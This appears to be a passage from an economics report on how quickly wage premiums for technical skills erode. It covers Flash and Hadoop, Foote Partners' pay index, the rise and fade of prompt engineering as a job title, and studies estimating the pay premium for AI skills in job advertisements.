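Suppose clients buy 1,000 hours of Flash work a month at $25 an hour, and five years later they buy 200 hours at the same rate. Their monthly spending has fallen from $25,000 to $5,000, but a wage regression would show the same premium in both years. So would a study of job advertisements, because it compares pay only in the advertisements that still exist. The premium would appear not to erode, even though the amount of work had halved about every two years.

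Anyone who uses pay data to judge how long a skill will last therefore also needs the number of openings or hours. Flash's decline showed in the number of openings but not in the hourly rate. Even openings were slow to show the trend, because clients first finished projects they had already planned. In August 2010, four months after Apple's letter, the *Wall Street Journal* reported rising demand for Flash specialists.

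Most individual developers lost much less than the market did, because they found other work. That was probably easier for them than for many employees, because freelancers on the site moved between short projects, could learn while earning, and had many related skills to choose from. An employee whose firm uses an outdated system may have to change employers to get experience with a newer one. Horton and Tambe list these features as limits on how far their findings apply elsewhere.

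### Hadoop and the firms that could use it

Hadoop is free software that stores and processes very large data sets by splitting the work among many computers. Unlike Flash developers, Hadoop specialists began the 2010s with a skill that more and more employers wanted.

In *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, Tambe (2014) measured early investment in Hadoop by counting the employees at each firm who listed Hadoop and related tools on LinkedIn. From 2006 to 2011, Hadoop investment was associated with 3 percent faster productivity growth, but only at firms that held a lot of data and were in places where other firms were also investing in Hadoop, so that enough local workers had the right skills.

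Location mattered less for mature tools such as databases that use SQL, a language for retrieving data. Workers could learn SQL at universities and elsewhere, so firms did not depend on nearby firms to train them.

Firms that adopted Hadoop early may have been better managed in other ways, so the 3 percent is not necessarily the effect of the software. But the two conditions make this explanation less likely, because good management alone should have raised productivity at firms with little data too.

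Tambe measured productivity, not pay, but the findings suggest why an early wage premium for Hadoop might not last. At first, people learned Hadoop mainly by working at one of the few firms that used it, which kept the skill scarce. That barrier disappeared once universities and online courses taught it. The findings also suggest that the return to learning Hadoop depended on the employer, since a firm without much data had little reason to pay extra for the skill.

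### A dip in 2014

Foote Partners, a research firm that sells data on technology workers' pay, was the first to report a fall in Hadoop pay. The firm asks employers how much extra cash they pay for particular skills and certifications, as a percentage of base salary. Its co-founder, David Foote, told ISACA, a professional association for IT workers, that the firm has collected these figures since 1999 and updates them every 90 days.

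According to BigDATAwire's *Big Data Job Market Unexpectedly Cooled in 2014* (2015), Foote Partners found that the market value of 58 big-data skills fell by about 5 percent on average. Pay premiums for 31 skills without a certification, including Hadoop, fell by 3 percent in the second half of 2014 but still ended the year slightly higher. Premiums for 37 certifications rose by more than 10 percent over the year, although they lost some ground towards the end. The 5 percent therefore seems to describe a dip within the year rather than a fall over the whole year. The two groups also add up to 68, not 58.

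A 5 percent fall in a premium is also much smaller than a 5 percent fall in pay. If a skill adds 14 percent to a worker's salary and that premium falls by 5 percent, the skill still adds 13.3 percent.

Foote's explanation was that employers had hired specialists without changing how they shared data or made decisions, and were disappointed with the results of their big-data projects. This agrees with Tambe's finding that the software benefited only certain kinds of firms. Foote expected the premiums to recover within one or two years.

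### Data and cloud skills before and after 2018

Longer-run evidence suggests that they did not. Josten, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *What Skills Pay More?*, used about 1.3 million advertisements for professional jobs at large companies in the United States. They grouped skills that tend to appear in the same advertisements and compared 2014–2015 with 2018 to early 2020. The advertisements did not state pay, so Josten and colleagues matched each one to the official average pay for its occupation and state.

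The table shows how often employers asked for each group of skills, and how much higher average pay was where the share of advertisements asking for that group was 10 percentage points higher. The estimates control for detailed occupation, state and industry.

| Skill group | Share of advertisements, 2014–15 | Share, 2018–20 | Pay difference, 2014–15 | Pay difference, 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
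| Big data (Hadoop, Spark, Hive) | 1.6% | 2.5% | +1.8% | −1.2% |
| Cloud computing | 1.8% | 4.9% | +3.3% | −0.4% |
| Programming (Java, SQL, JavaScript) | 13.6% | 13.0% | −0.9% | −1.1% |
| Machine learning (TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras) | almost none | 0.2% | no estimate | +5.8% |

The paper's text gives 0.57 percent for cloud computing in 2014–15, but its regression coefficient and dollar figure both imply 3.3 percent.

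The premium for big-data skills disappeared in about four years, while the share of advertisements asking for them rose by half. Demand for cloud skills nearly tripled, and their premium disappeared too. With Flash, by contrast, demand collapsed but pay held up. The supply of people with data and cloud skills probably grew faster than demand, which is also Josten and colleagues' explanation.

The evidence that the estimates fell is stronger than the evidence that they became negative. Josten and colleagues ran five versions of the regression with increasingly detailed controls, and the estimates for big data and cloud computing were lower in the later period in all five. But the later estimate for big data was positive in two versions and negative in three. Employers are unlikely to pay someone less for knowing Hadoop, so the negative estimates probably reflect other differences between the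 jobs.

The pay figures are averages for whole occupations, so they also can't show what any one worker gained from learning Hadoop. If few people in an occupation use it, a premium for them would barely change the average.

Some of the premium may have moved to newer tools. Machine-learning programs such as TensorFlow were almost absent from job advertisements in 2014–15, so Josten and colleagues included them only in the later regression. The later estimate for big data therefore compares jobs with the same demand for machine learning. Because employers who wanted machine-learning programs often wanted big-data tools as well, any extra pay for people who knew both would tend to count towards the newer skill. Someone who learned Hadoop in 2014 and nothing afterwards would lose that part of the premium whether it moved to newer tools or disappeared.

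Employers may also have started to take the older skills for granted. Josten and colleagues suggest this for programming, which had a negative estimate in both periods. The best programming jobs require Java or SQL as a matter of course, so only advertisements for middling jobs mention them. The same could have happened to Hadoop.

### Several hundred skills at once

Flash and Hadoop are only two cases, and both became well known partly because of how they rose or fell. Foote Partners' index covers hundreds of skills without a certification, and most of its recent changes are small. Foote Partners (2021) reported a slight fall in the average value of 630 such skills in the third quarter of 2021. Foote Partners (2023) reported a 0.2 percent fall for 694 of them in a quarter, and a 1 percent fall over the preceding twelve months in the average premium for all the skills and certifications it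 tracked.

The decline then accelerated. Network World's *IT certification pay surges as noncertified skills slump* (2026) reports that the average premium for 746 uncertified skills fell 2.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the steepest quarterly fall since 2002. The data came from 5,112 employers in the United States and Canada. The table gives the half-life that each of Foote's recent figures would imply if the premium kept falling at the same rate.

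| Skills | Change in premium | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| All 746 uncertified skills | −2.2% in one quarter | 8 years |
| Uncertified AI skills | −4% in a year | 17 years |
| Systems and networking | −7.6% in a year | 9 years |
| Web and e-commerce development | −9.7% in a year | 7 years |
| Databases and data management | −10.9% in a year | 6 years |
| Some widely held security and cloud certifications | −30% to −55% in two years | 2 to 4 years |

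The first row extrapolates from a single exceptional quarter, so it is the least reliable. The sums are also modest. Dubie (2026), in *Network architecture pay climbs amid AI shift*, reports that the average premium for an uncertified skill is about 9 percent of base salary. For someone earning $100,000, that is $9,000 a year, and a 2.2 percent fall in the premium is about $200.

According to Foote, the certifications in the last row lost value because too many people had earned them. ISACA's *Certifications and the Paycheck Trends and Truth* describes the same pattern for hundreds of certifications in almost two decades of Foote's data. The certifications in the table lost value much faster than most uncertified skills.

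Foote's figures have an advantage over most wage regressions. Employers report the extra cash they pay for a named skill, so the figures should not include the higher salary a capable worker would earn anyway. But the employers are the firm's partners, not a random sample. Foote Partners also sells regular updates, which are worth more to customers when pay is volatile, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing change.

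Changes to Foote's list of skills are another difficulty. The list grew from 630 uncertified skills in 2021 to 752 by August 2026, and the number of AI-related skills and certifications on it rose from 57 to about 136 in two years. If Foote adds skills as they become fashionable and drops them as they fall out of use, the average premium will have a much longer half-life than the premium for a typical skill. The broad category of computer use has the same problem.

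Foote reports that the premium in networking is moving from routine work to design. Software now does more of the monitoring, basic troubleshooting and configuration, and pay for those tasks is falling, while network architecture earns a premium of 20 percent. Foote says employers pay this premium for the ability to make expensive decisions about the whole company's network correctly, not for knowledge of networking as such. The index records only the premium, so the explanation is Foote's judgement, but it matches the move to complementary skills that Spitz-Oener described for computer users in Germany.

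## Prompt engineering since 2023

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording instructions, called prompts, so that an AI model gives better answers. Employers began paying for it soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, making it the first AI-tool skill with a track record. The job title "prompt engineer" faded within about two years, but employers began listing the skill in advertisements for other jobs.

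### The job title

In March 2023, Fortune (2023) found advertisements for prompt engineers that ranged from remote contract work at $200 an hour to full-time jobs at up to $335,000 a year. Employers often welcomed people with no technical background. These are posted wages from the top of the range, so they are weak evidence of what a typical prompt engineer earned.

Searches for prompt engineer roles on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then quickly fell back to 20 to 30, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by People Matters. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* cites a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among new roles their companies were considering. By May 2025 the role was "already obsolete", according to Fore's (2025) *This six-figure role was predicted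 to be the next big thing*. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore that prompt engineering was still a good skill but "not an entire title".

For *Prompt Engineer* (2025), Vu and Oppenlaender collected LinkedIn advertisements from 60 countries on 7 April 2025, covering prompt engineers and four established occupations: data engineers, data analysts, data scientists and machine learning engineers. After removing duplicates, they found that 72 of about 20,700 advertisements, less than 0.5 percent, were for prompt engineers. They probably missed some similar jobs because they searched for exact titles and left out "AI engineer", which overlaps with prompt engineering.

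Vu and Oppenlaender think the count is close to the peak, because in early 2025 people still wrote most prompts by hand, but they have no earlier or later count to compare it with. The job was certainly rare in 2025, but it may always have been rare.

### The skill in other advertisements

In the same LinkedIn data, "prompt engineering" appears as a required skill 47 times in advertisements for prompt engineers and 285 times in those for the other four occupations, so six out of seven mentions came from jobs with a different title. But the other occupations had nearly 300 times as many advertisements, and only about 1.4 percent of those listed the skill.

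Other sources also suggest that the skill is spreading. *AI is driving mass layoffs in tech* (Paoli and Lichtenberg, 2025) uses data from the labour-market firm Lightcast to report that more than 66,000 job advertisements listed generative AI as a skill in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. Prompt engineering was the fourth most common generative-AI skill. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) finds a sharp rise in mentions after 2021 among 150,000 advertisements, but it combines twelve datasets, so changes in the mix could explain part of the rise. According to TechSpot, employers usually make prompt engineering part of jobs such as machine learning engineer.

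Employers have also begun to put "AI" in the titles of ordinary jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 159 American job titles in early 2023 for which at least five advertisements in a quarter included "AI" in the heading. By early 2026 there were 822, and 63 percent of them were outside tech. A skill that moves from a specialist title into the requirements of many jobs may be becoming a condition of being hired. None of these sources measures a wage premium for prompting on its own.

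### What step-by-step prompting still adds

The best-known technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that language models solved more problems if the prompt included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested whether this and similar techniques still help. They used about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten sets, on subjects including medicine, physics and mathematics.

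One study compared a direct prompt, which asked only for the letter of the answer, with seven other techniques. Three told the model to think step by step, in different words. One told it to make a plan first, and another told it to write similar questions before answering. Of the last two, one repeated the question and the other had the model write a background document. The study used the same questions for every technique and the same software to read the answers.

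Eight of the models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, ran without built-in reasoning. With the direct prompt they answered 48.3 percent of the questions correctly. The five techniques that asked for thinking, planning or similar questions raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points. The differences among the five were within chance, so the elaborate versions did not clearly outperform the plain phrase. Repeating the question did not help, and writing a background document first lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

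Four other models reason before answering, regardless of the prompt. No technique changed their accuracy by more than 0.51 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Switching on built-in reasoning sometimes makes a larger difference than changing a prompt's wording. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 12.7 points but that of Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2.1 points. The smaller gain was less than the five techniques added for the models without built-in reasoning. Part of what prompt engineers knew how to get out of a model had become available as a product setting.

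The two groups contained different models, so the study does not follow one model as it improves. Preet and colleagues also used each technique's published wording without tuning it, and tested the largest commercial models only with the direct prompt.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested a large commercial model, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone. But even when the prompt asked for no working, the model wrote a long answer to 79 percent of the questions. When the researchers prevented this by starting the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 16.0 points over those short answers.

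Working through a problem in writing is still valuable, but the model now does most of it without being told. Asking for it adds 2.7 points. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers, which makes asking for it even less useful.

### Techniques that age differently

Some prompting techniques lose their value faster than others. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models on 195 Python programming tasks. The table shows how many more or fewer programs passed their tests with each technique than with a plain request, averaged over three runs.

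| Model | Two worked examples | "Step by step" | Step by step, with correct and faulty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older) | +10% | −1% | +8% |
| GPT-4o (newer) | +3% | −2% | +9% |
| Qwen2 (older) | −6% | −3% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5 (newer) | +2% | −1% | +6% |
| Mistral-7B (older) | +11% | +10% | +7% |
| Mistral-Large (newer) | +12% | −4% | +12% |

Worked examples helped the newer GPT model less than half as much as the older one, the newer Mistral model about as much as the older one, and the newer Qwen model somewhat more. Faulty examples helped every newer model. The differences are small, since 10 percent is about eight programs, and all six models date from 2023 or 2024. Mistral-Large is also many times bigger than Mistral-7B, so those two models differ in size as well as version.

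A prompting technique can even start to lower a model's accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, on school word problems. It solved 83.8 percent when given only the problem and at most 74.2 percent when the prompt also contained worked examples from the standard problem set. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model by imposing a different style of solution. The examples still helped Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of similar size, whose score rose from 67 to about 80 percent.

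*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o's answer depended on the prompt. A host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come, so the correct answer is 12 bags. When told only to think step by step, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice and answered 9. With Khan's prompt, which had strict rules, including a ban on outside knowledge, the model answered correctly.

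On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 97 percent with the rules and 93 percent with the simple prompt, a difference of four problems in a single run. On 1,317 problems, the rules lowered GPT-5's score from 96.4 to 94.0 percent because the model followed them too literally. Khan's label for the GPT-5 version includes an October 2024 date, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested.

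Some popular prompting advice may never have been worth much. Researchers at Wharton told six models to act as experts before answering graduate-level questions, and Knowledge at Wharton reports no consistent gain, although the leading developers' guidance often recommended this technique. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* that small changes in a prompt can produce very different results from the same model. A user who tries a technique only a few times can easily credit it with a result that came from chance.

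### Software that writes the prompt

Where wording still matters, software can write some of the prompts. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes a program that turns a plain request into detailed instructions for a particular model. Compared with sending the request directly, it raised average scores by 22 to 29 percent for the Qwen and commercial models in the test. On reading questions, a ready-made set of instructions cut a very small Llama model's score from 0.207 to 0.048, while the program's instructions raised it to 0.492.

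Ordinary users also seem to write less explicit prompts. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that named the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points, as more people pasted in text or implied the request. The prompts come from conversations that users chose to share publicly, and the people who did so may have differed between the two years.

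### Users who adapt to a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that prompting skill keeps its value. The researchers recruited participants online in December 2023 and analysed results from 1,893 of them. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts to make an image model reproduce a target picture. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

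The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of three systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting every prompt. Participants were not told which system they had. Software then scored how closely the pictures matched the target.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Those prompts scored 0.0084 higher than they had on DALL-E 2, which is 51 percent of the gain. The rest came from the prompts that DALL-E 3 users wrote, which were 24 percent longer and more descriptive. These longer prompts brought no measurable benefit on DALL-E 2.

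Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the prompt's meaning, which is harmful when the goal is an exact copy.

The even split between model and prompts is uncertain. The estimate for the prompts is 0.0079, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.001 to 0.015. The experiment also covers only one upgrade to an image model. The tests from 2025 and 2026 described above used prompts written by researchers or software, so they don't measure how much people gain by adapting to a newer model.

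Even if half the gain depends on the user, employers wouldn't necessarily pay a premium for the skill. It may make a large difference to the work, but a skill that almost anyone can learn in half an hour may not be scarce. The participants were not experts. They learned what the new model could do by trial and error, in a session with a median length of 22 minutes, and people of all skill levels seemed to benefit about equally from adapting.

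### What did not depend on the model

The techniques that lost the most value were those that made up for weaknesses in particular models, such as answering before working out the problem. When developers fixed those weaknesses, the techniques became unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance.

Even a better model still needs information about what the user wants. Rudyk and colleagues summarise an earlier programming study by Khojah and colleagues, in which telling the model the function's name and expected inputs was one of the two additions that clearly improved the code. Telling it to think step by step or to act as a good developer had no significant effect. In the image experiment, too, the useful change was a fuller description of the picture.

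The ability to recognise a good answer should also outlast any one model. Someone who notices that nine gift bags is wrong can correct GPT-4o or its successor, while someone who only knows Khan's rules has a technique that may fail with the next version. None of these experiments tests this directly, because the image experiment showed everyone the target picture and the question sets came with complete questions and an answer key. They measure how much wording matters once someone has decided what to ask and what counts as right.

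Knowing what a client needs and judging whether a contract is sound are not skills specific to AI. They come mostly from experience on the job, and employers paid for them before 2023. If AI makes them more valuable, the extra pay may go to experienced lawyers or designers, including some who never learned a prompting technique.

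## AI skills in job advertisements, 2018–2026

Many job advertisements list both pay and desired skills, so researchers can compare the pay in advertisements that ask for AI skills with the pay in those that don't. Their estimates of the premium range from about 1 percent to 62 percent. Most of the estimates use data from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass Technologies), which also supplied Deming and Noray's advertisements, so they differ mostly because of how researchers define AI skills and make their comparisons.

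### The main estimates

The first large estimate of the wage premium for AI skills comes from *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021), which studied American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, before ChatGPT. Advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 11 percent higher pay than others from the same firm, and 5 percent higher pay than others with the same job title.

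Two later estimates are British. *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, 2025) found a premium of 23 percent for AI skills, larger than that for a master's degree. *The Digital Skill Premium* (Garcia-Lazaro, Mendez-Astudillo and colleagues, 2025) found that digital skills of all kinds added 5.8 percent to pay within the same role. According to *Pay and Beyond*, which summarises both studies, the second study's premium for AI and cybersecurity skills was about 9 percent.

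*Pay and Beyond*, the Oxford study of about ten million American advertisements, shares two researchers with the work behind the 23 percent figure. Its October 2026 version covers 2018 to 2025. It counts an advertisement as an AI job if it lists at least one of 279 skills in Lightcast's artificial intelligence and machine learning category. Lightcast itself estimates the premium at 28 percent.

The highest figures come from three yearly PwC reports. The table lists all these estimates beside those of Koll and colleagues, who separated skill in building AI from skill in using it.

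| Study | Advertisements | Compared with | Premium for AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alekseeva and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Same firm | 11% |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Same job title | 5% |
| Bone and colleagues | UK | Others, adjusted for education | 23% |
| Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues | UK | Similar roles | about 9%, with cybersecurity |
| Lightcast | Its own database | All others | 28% |
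| PwC, 2024 report | US, 2023 | Same occupation | 25% |
| PwC, 2025 report | Many countries, 2024 | Same occupation | 56% |
| PwC, 2026 report | 27 countries and territories, 2025 | Same sector | 62% |
| *Pay and Beyond* | US, 2018–2025 | Same industry, state, schooling and experience | almost 30% by late 2025 |
| Koll and colleagues, building AI | US, 2020–2024 | Same firm and year, with other controls | 9.2% |
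| Koll and colleagues, using AI | US, 2020–2024 | Same firm and year, with other controls | 4.0% |

Estimates of the wage premium fall as the comparison gets stricter. Those above 20 percent come from studies that did not compare advertisements from the same employer, and those of 11 percent or less come from studies that compared jobs within a firm, job title or role.

The Oxford premium may be slightly higher than the reported figure of almost 30 percent. The paper plots a value approaching 0.3. If that value is a coefficient from a regression on log pay, the kind of wage equation the paper uses elsewhere, it corresponds to a premium of up to 35 percent.

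### PwC's 25, 56 and 62 percent

PwC's three reports did not measure the same thing, so they do not establish that the premium more than doubled in two years, though they seem to show this when read in order.

The 25 percent premium in the 2024 report was the average for the United States alone. PwC compared AI and non-AI advertisements within the same occupation and found smaller averages elsewhere: 14 percent in the UK, 11 percent in Canada, 7 percent in Singapore and 6 percent in Australia. The premium for a single occupation also varied widely between countries. For database designers and administrators, it was 58 percent in the UK and 8 percent in Canada. If employers were paying for the same skill, the two figures would probably be closer. The gap probably reflects small samples or differences in how senior the jobs were.

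PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), which covers six continents, gives an average wage premium of 56 percent for AI skills, "up from 25%". Adding countries with smaller premia should have lowered the average, so the calculation probably changed in other ways too. PwC also wrote that it had compared workers who differ only in whether they have AI skills. But according to its methodology appendix, it compared advertisements for the same occupation, which can still differ in seniority, city and employer.

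PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) illustrates its 62 percent wage premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. But the comparison covers whole sectors, so a lawyer with AI skills is compared with receptionists and clerks as well as with other lawyers.

The sector figures show the effect of this choice. The premium was 16 percent in government and 118 percent in consumer markets. In the United States, PwC found a premium of 150 percent in consumer markets. In such a sector, advertisements that ask for AI skills are probably for analysts and engineers at head office, while many of the others are for shop and warehouse staff. Most of the 150 percent is therefore likely to be the ordinary pay gap between those jobs.

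The reported British wage premium for AI skills rose fastest, from 11 percent in PwC's *AI-exposed sectors see pay and productivity uplift* (2025) to 34.2 percent in PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). A headline point in the 2026 press release is that wages for workers with AI skills had tripled, but only the premium had tripled.

For the premium to rise from 11 to 34.2 percent within a year, pay in AI advertisements would have to rise 21 percent relative to pay in other advertisements. That would be an extraordinary change, and a simpler explanation is that the comparison switched from occupations to sectors.

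An influx of AI developers does not explain the rise in the average premium. PwC counted about 66,000 more British advertisements for AI users in 2025 and only 2,600 more for AI developers. Developers' share of AI advertisements fell from about 11 to 8 percent, which should have lowered the average premium if developers earn more.

### Senior jobs and a gap that halves

In December 2026 NextChapter compared advertised pay for jobs that ask for AI skills with advertised pay for other jobs. The medians were $195,000 and $133,000, a raw gap of about 47 percent. After NextChapter matched jobs on function, level and industry, the gap was 20 percent, or about half the raw gap when both are measured in logs.

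Seniority affects the measured premium because employers ask for AI skills more often in senior jobs. Suppose senior jobs pay $180,000 and junior jobs pay $90,000, and AI skills add nothing to either. If 60 percent of AI advertisements and 20 percent of other advertisements are for senior jobs, average pay is $144,000 in the first group and $108,000 in the second. The raw premium is 33 percent, all of it due to seniority.

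The remaining 20 percent could still include other differences, because NextChapter did not match on employer or location. Controlling for employer lowered Koll and colleagues' log premium for new skills by a third, and a similar reduction would lower NextChapter's premium from 20 percent to about 13 percent.

The raw gap of 47 percent is a poor estimate of what a worker would gain by learning an AI tool and staying in the same job, but the matched gap leaves out any gain from promotion.

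### Building AI and using it

Koll and colleagues provide the only estimates in the table that isolate the skill of using AI tools. They counted a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the advertisements listing it appeared in 2010 or 2011. TikTok and ChatGPT qualify, while Microsoft Office does not. They also required a skill to appear in at least 100 advertisements. Of the more than 33,000 skills in Lightcast's list, 2,046 met both conditions.

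To find the AI skills among them, they extended the list in Stanford University's yearly AI Index by asking ChatGPT to classify each new skill as one for building AI tools, one for using them, or neither.

Their main equation is

log wage = β × new skill + firm-year + occupation-year + county-year + pay-period-year + number of skills

Here β is the premium. The terms for firms, occupations, counties and pay periods resemble worker fixed effects, but give each group its own level of pay for each year. The pay-period term separates hourly from yearly pay. The last term controls for the number of skills listed, because demanding jobs tend to list more. The equation therefore compares an advertisement that lists a new skill with one that lists an older skill instead.

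With these controls, advertisements that list any new skill offer 4.4 percent more pay. The strictest comparison, among near-identical jobs at the same firm, gives 2.4 percent. The next table shows the premium for each group of new skills, in percent.

| New skills listed | Main comparison | Strictest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Skills for building AI | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Skills for using AI | 4.0 | 1.4 |
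| New skills unrelated to AI | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The strictest comparison reduces the wage premium for using AI by about two thirds, but the premium for building it by only about a third. Much of the 4.0 percent premium for AI users therefore reflects the kinds of jobs and places where firms ask for the skill.

It also leaves the premium for using AI no larger than the premium for other new skills. The difference between 1.4 and 1.6 percent is well within the margin of error. This comparison works like the pencil test from the German research, with other new skills in place of pencils. Employers offer slightly more when they list an AI tool, but the premium is about the same when they list any other recent skill.

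At the sample's average advertised wage of $30.68 an hour, 1.4 percent is about $900 a year for a full-time worker. For the worker in the earlier example, who earns $80,000 and spent $2,000 learning a tool, it would be $1,120 a year, so the skill would have to stay useful for almost two years to repay the $2,000.

The premium for building AI is probably real, though its size is less certain. In *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?*, a discussion paper from the IZA research institute, Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire (2025) also found a premium, using a survey of adult workers in 29 European countries. AI developers, whom they defined as people who write programs using AI algorithms, earned significantly more than comparable workers, including other programmers.

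They then split the pay gap into a part explained by measured differences between the two groups and an unexplained part, which was large. The unexplained part may be what employers pay for AI skill, or it may reflect talent and other traits that the survey did not record.

A study that combines builders with users overstates the premium for someone who only learns to use a tool. In Koll and colleagues' main comparison, the combined premium is 7.6 percent, almost twice the premium for users. But studies separate the two groups differently. PwC classifies about 89 percent of American AI advertisements in 2025 as user roles. Koll and colleagues' combined premium is much closer to the premium for builders, which suggests that building skills are far more common in their AI group than in PwC's. Their study may therefore count some skills as building AI that PwC counts as using it.

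### What else raises pay in the same advertisements

New skills tend to appear together in advertisements, and the pay offered rises with the number requested. In Koll and colleagues' strictest comparison, advertisements with one new skill offer 1.6 percent more than those with none, and advertisements with four or more offer 6.0 percent more. Someone who learns only one tool is therefore unlikely to get the premium offered for a whole set of new technologies.

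A new job title does not by itself raise advertised pay. Koll and colleagues found that advertisements with a recently coined title and no new skill offered 0.3 percent less pay than others, while those with both a new title and a new skill offered about 3.5 percent more. This fits the history of the "prompt engineer" in that employers may base pay on what a job requires rather than on its title.

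The premium also depends on the kind of new skill. New skills in information technology carried a premium of about 9 percent, and those in business and data analysis 4 to 5 percent. Advertisements listing new skills in media and communications offered 3 to 4 percent less than others. This is probably because firms list these skills when they are standardising the work and can fill the job with cheaper staff, rather than because they deduct pay for the skills themselves. Some AI-tool skills could follow the same path, in which case an advertisement that mentions them would be a sign of a simpler job.

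Koll and colleagues also used patents to try to isolate the effect of technology. They used the number of breakthrough patents linked to the skills in each advertisement to predict whether it would list new skills. This method gave premia of 11 to 25 percent, and of more than 60 percent when they gave more weight to widely cited patents. The estimates are valid only if patents affect pay solely through the demand for new skills, which is doubtful. Jobs close to frontier technology may also pay more for scientific training, or because the firms are more profitable. The wide range of the results is another reason not to prefer them to the simpler estimates.

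### Employers and skill lists

Alekseeva and colleagues found that firms with more demand for AI skills also offered higher wages in their other vacancies. The figures from PwC, Lightcast and *Pay and Beyond* do not control for the employer, so they are probably too high.

*Pay and Beyond* compares the premium across employers of different sizes. Before late 2022 it was 15 to 20 percent in firms of every size. Afterwards it rose in all of them, but most in small and medium-sized firms, where it approached 30 percent. The researchers caution that an AI job may differ more from the typical job in a small firm than in a large one. A small firm that hires its first machine-learning engineer has few similar employees to compare that person with. The study also infers each firm's size from its number of advertisements in 2018, so some firms it counts as small may be fast-growing technology companies.

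Researchers update their lists of AI skills as the technology changes. Adding common products such as ChatGPT brings more ordinary office jobs into the AI group and lowers the measured premium, while adding the names of new programming tools brings in more engineers and raises it. The Oxford study avoids part of this problem by applying one list of 279 skills to every year, but the makeup of its AI group still changes because no employer could ask for ChatGPT experience in 2018.

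### Missing pay and wide ranges

Only about 36 percent of advertisements in the Oxford sample state a salary, and the rest cannot contribute to a wage estimate. The share is almost the same for AI jobs (35.2 percent) and other jobs (35.6 percent), which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. If employers leave out pay mainly when it is high and negotiable, and this is more common for AI jobs, the estimated premium is too low. It may be too high if employers state pay mainly when it is attractive.

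Pay-disclosure laws complicate comparisons over time. More American advertisements now state pay, partly because several states and cities require it. New York City's law took effect in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and California's and Washington's followed in January 2023. All three places have many well-paid technology jobs. If advertisements for highly paid AI jobs began to state pay, the premium would appear to rise after the release of ChatGPT even if no employer had changed its offers.

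The Oxford estimate adjusts for state and date, but not for changes within a state over time, so it cannot rule this out. Koll and colleagues compare advertisements from the same county and year, which removes most of the problem.

Advertised pay ranges cause a different error. When an advertisement offers $100,000 to $200,000, Koll and colleagues use the midpoint of $150,000. If most people start at $120,000, the midpoint is 25 percent too high. This error affects the premium only if AI jobs have wider ranges than other jobs, or if new employees in AI jobs start at a different point in the range.

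To check whether using midpoints inflated the premium for new skills, Koll and colleagues repeated the estimate using only advertisements that state a single pay figure. The premium in the strictest comparison fell from 2.4 to 1.4 percent, so part of the original premium may come from the midpoints. The drop may also reflect a difference between the samples, because firms that state a single figure may have more rigid pay scales and less room to reward any skill. Koll and colleagues did not report this check separately for AI-tool skills, so their original premium for those skills, also 1.4 percent, may be somewhat too high.

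### Whether advertised pay is informative

Koll and colleagues cite *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information* (Batra, Michaud and Mongey, 2023) for the finding that employers often left pay out or stated it as a broad range. If few advertisements state pay, and those that do are unusual, even a very large sample can give a misleading wage premium.

Hazell and Taska (2025) found in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* that advertised pay in the Lightcast data closely tracks the average pay of new employees in the Current Population Survey across states, industries and occupations. They give three reasons why it should. Employers fill most vacancies quickly, so the stated pay is rarely out of date. Advertising costs money, which discourages employers from leaving old advertisements online. Many workers also accept the stated pay without bargaining.

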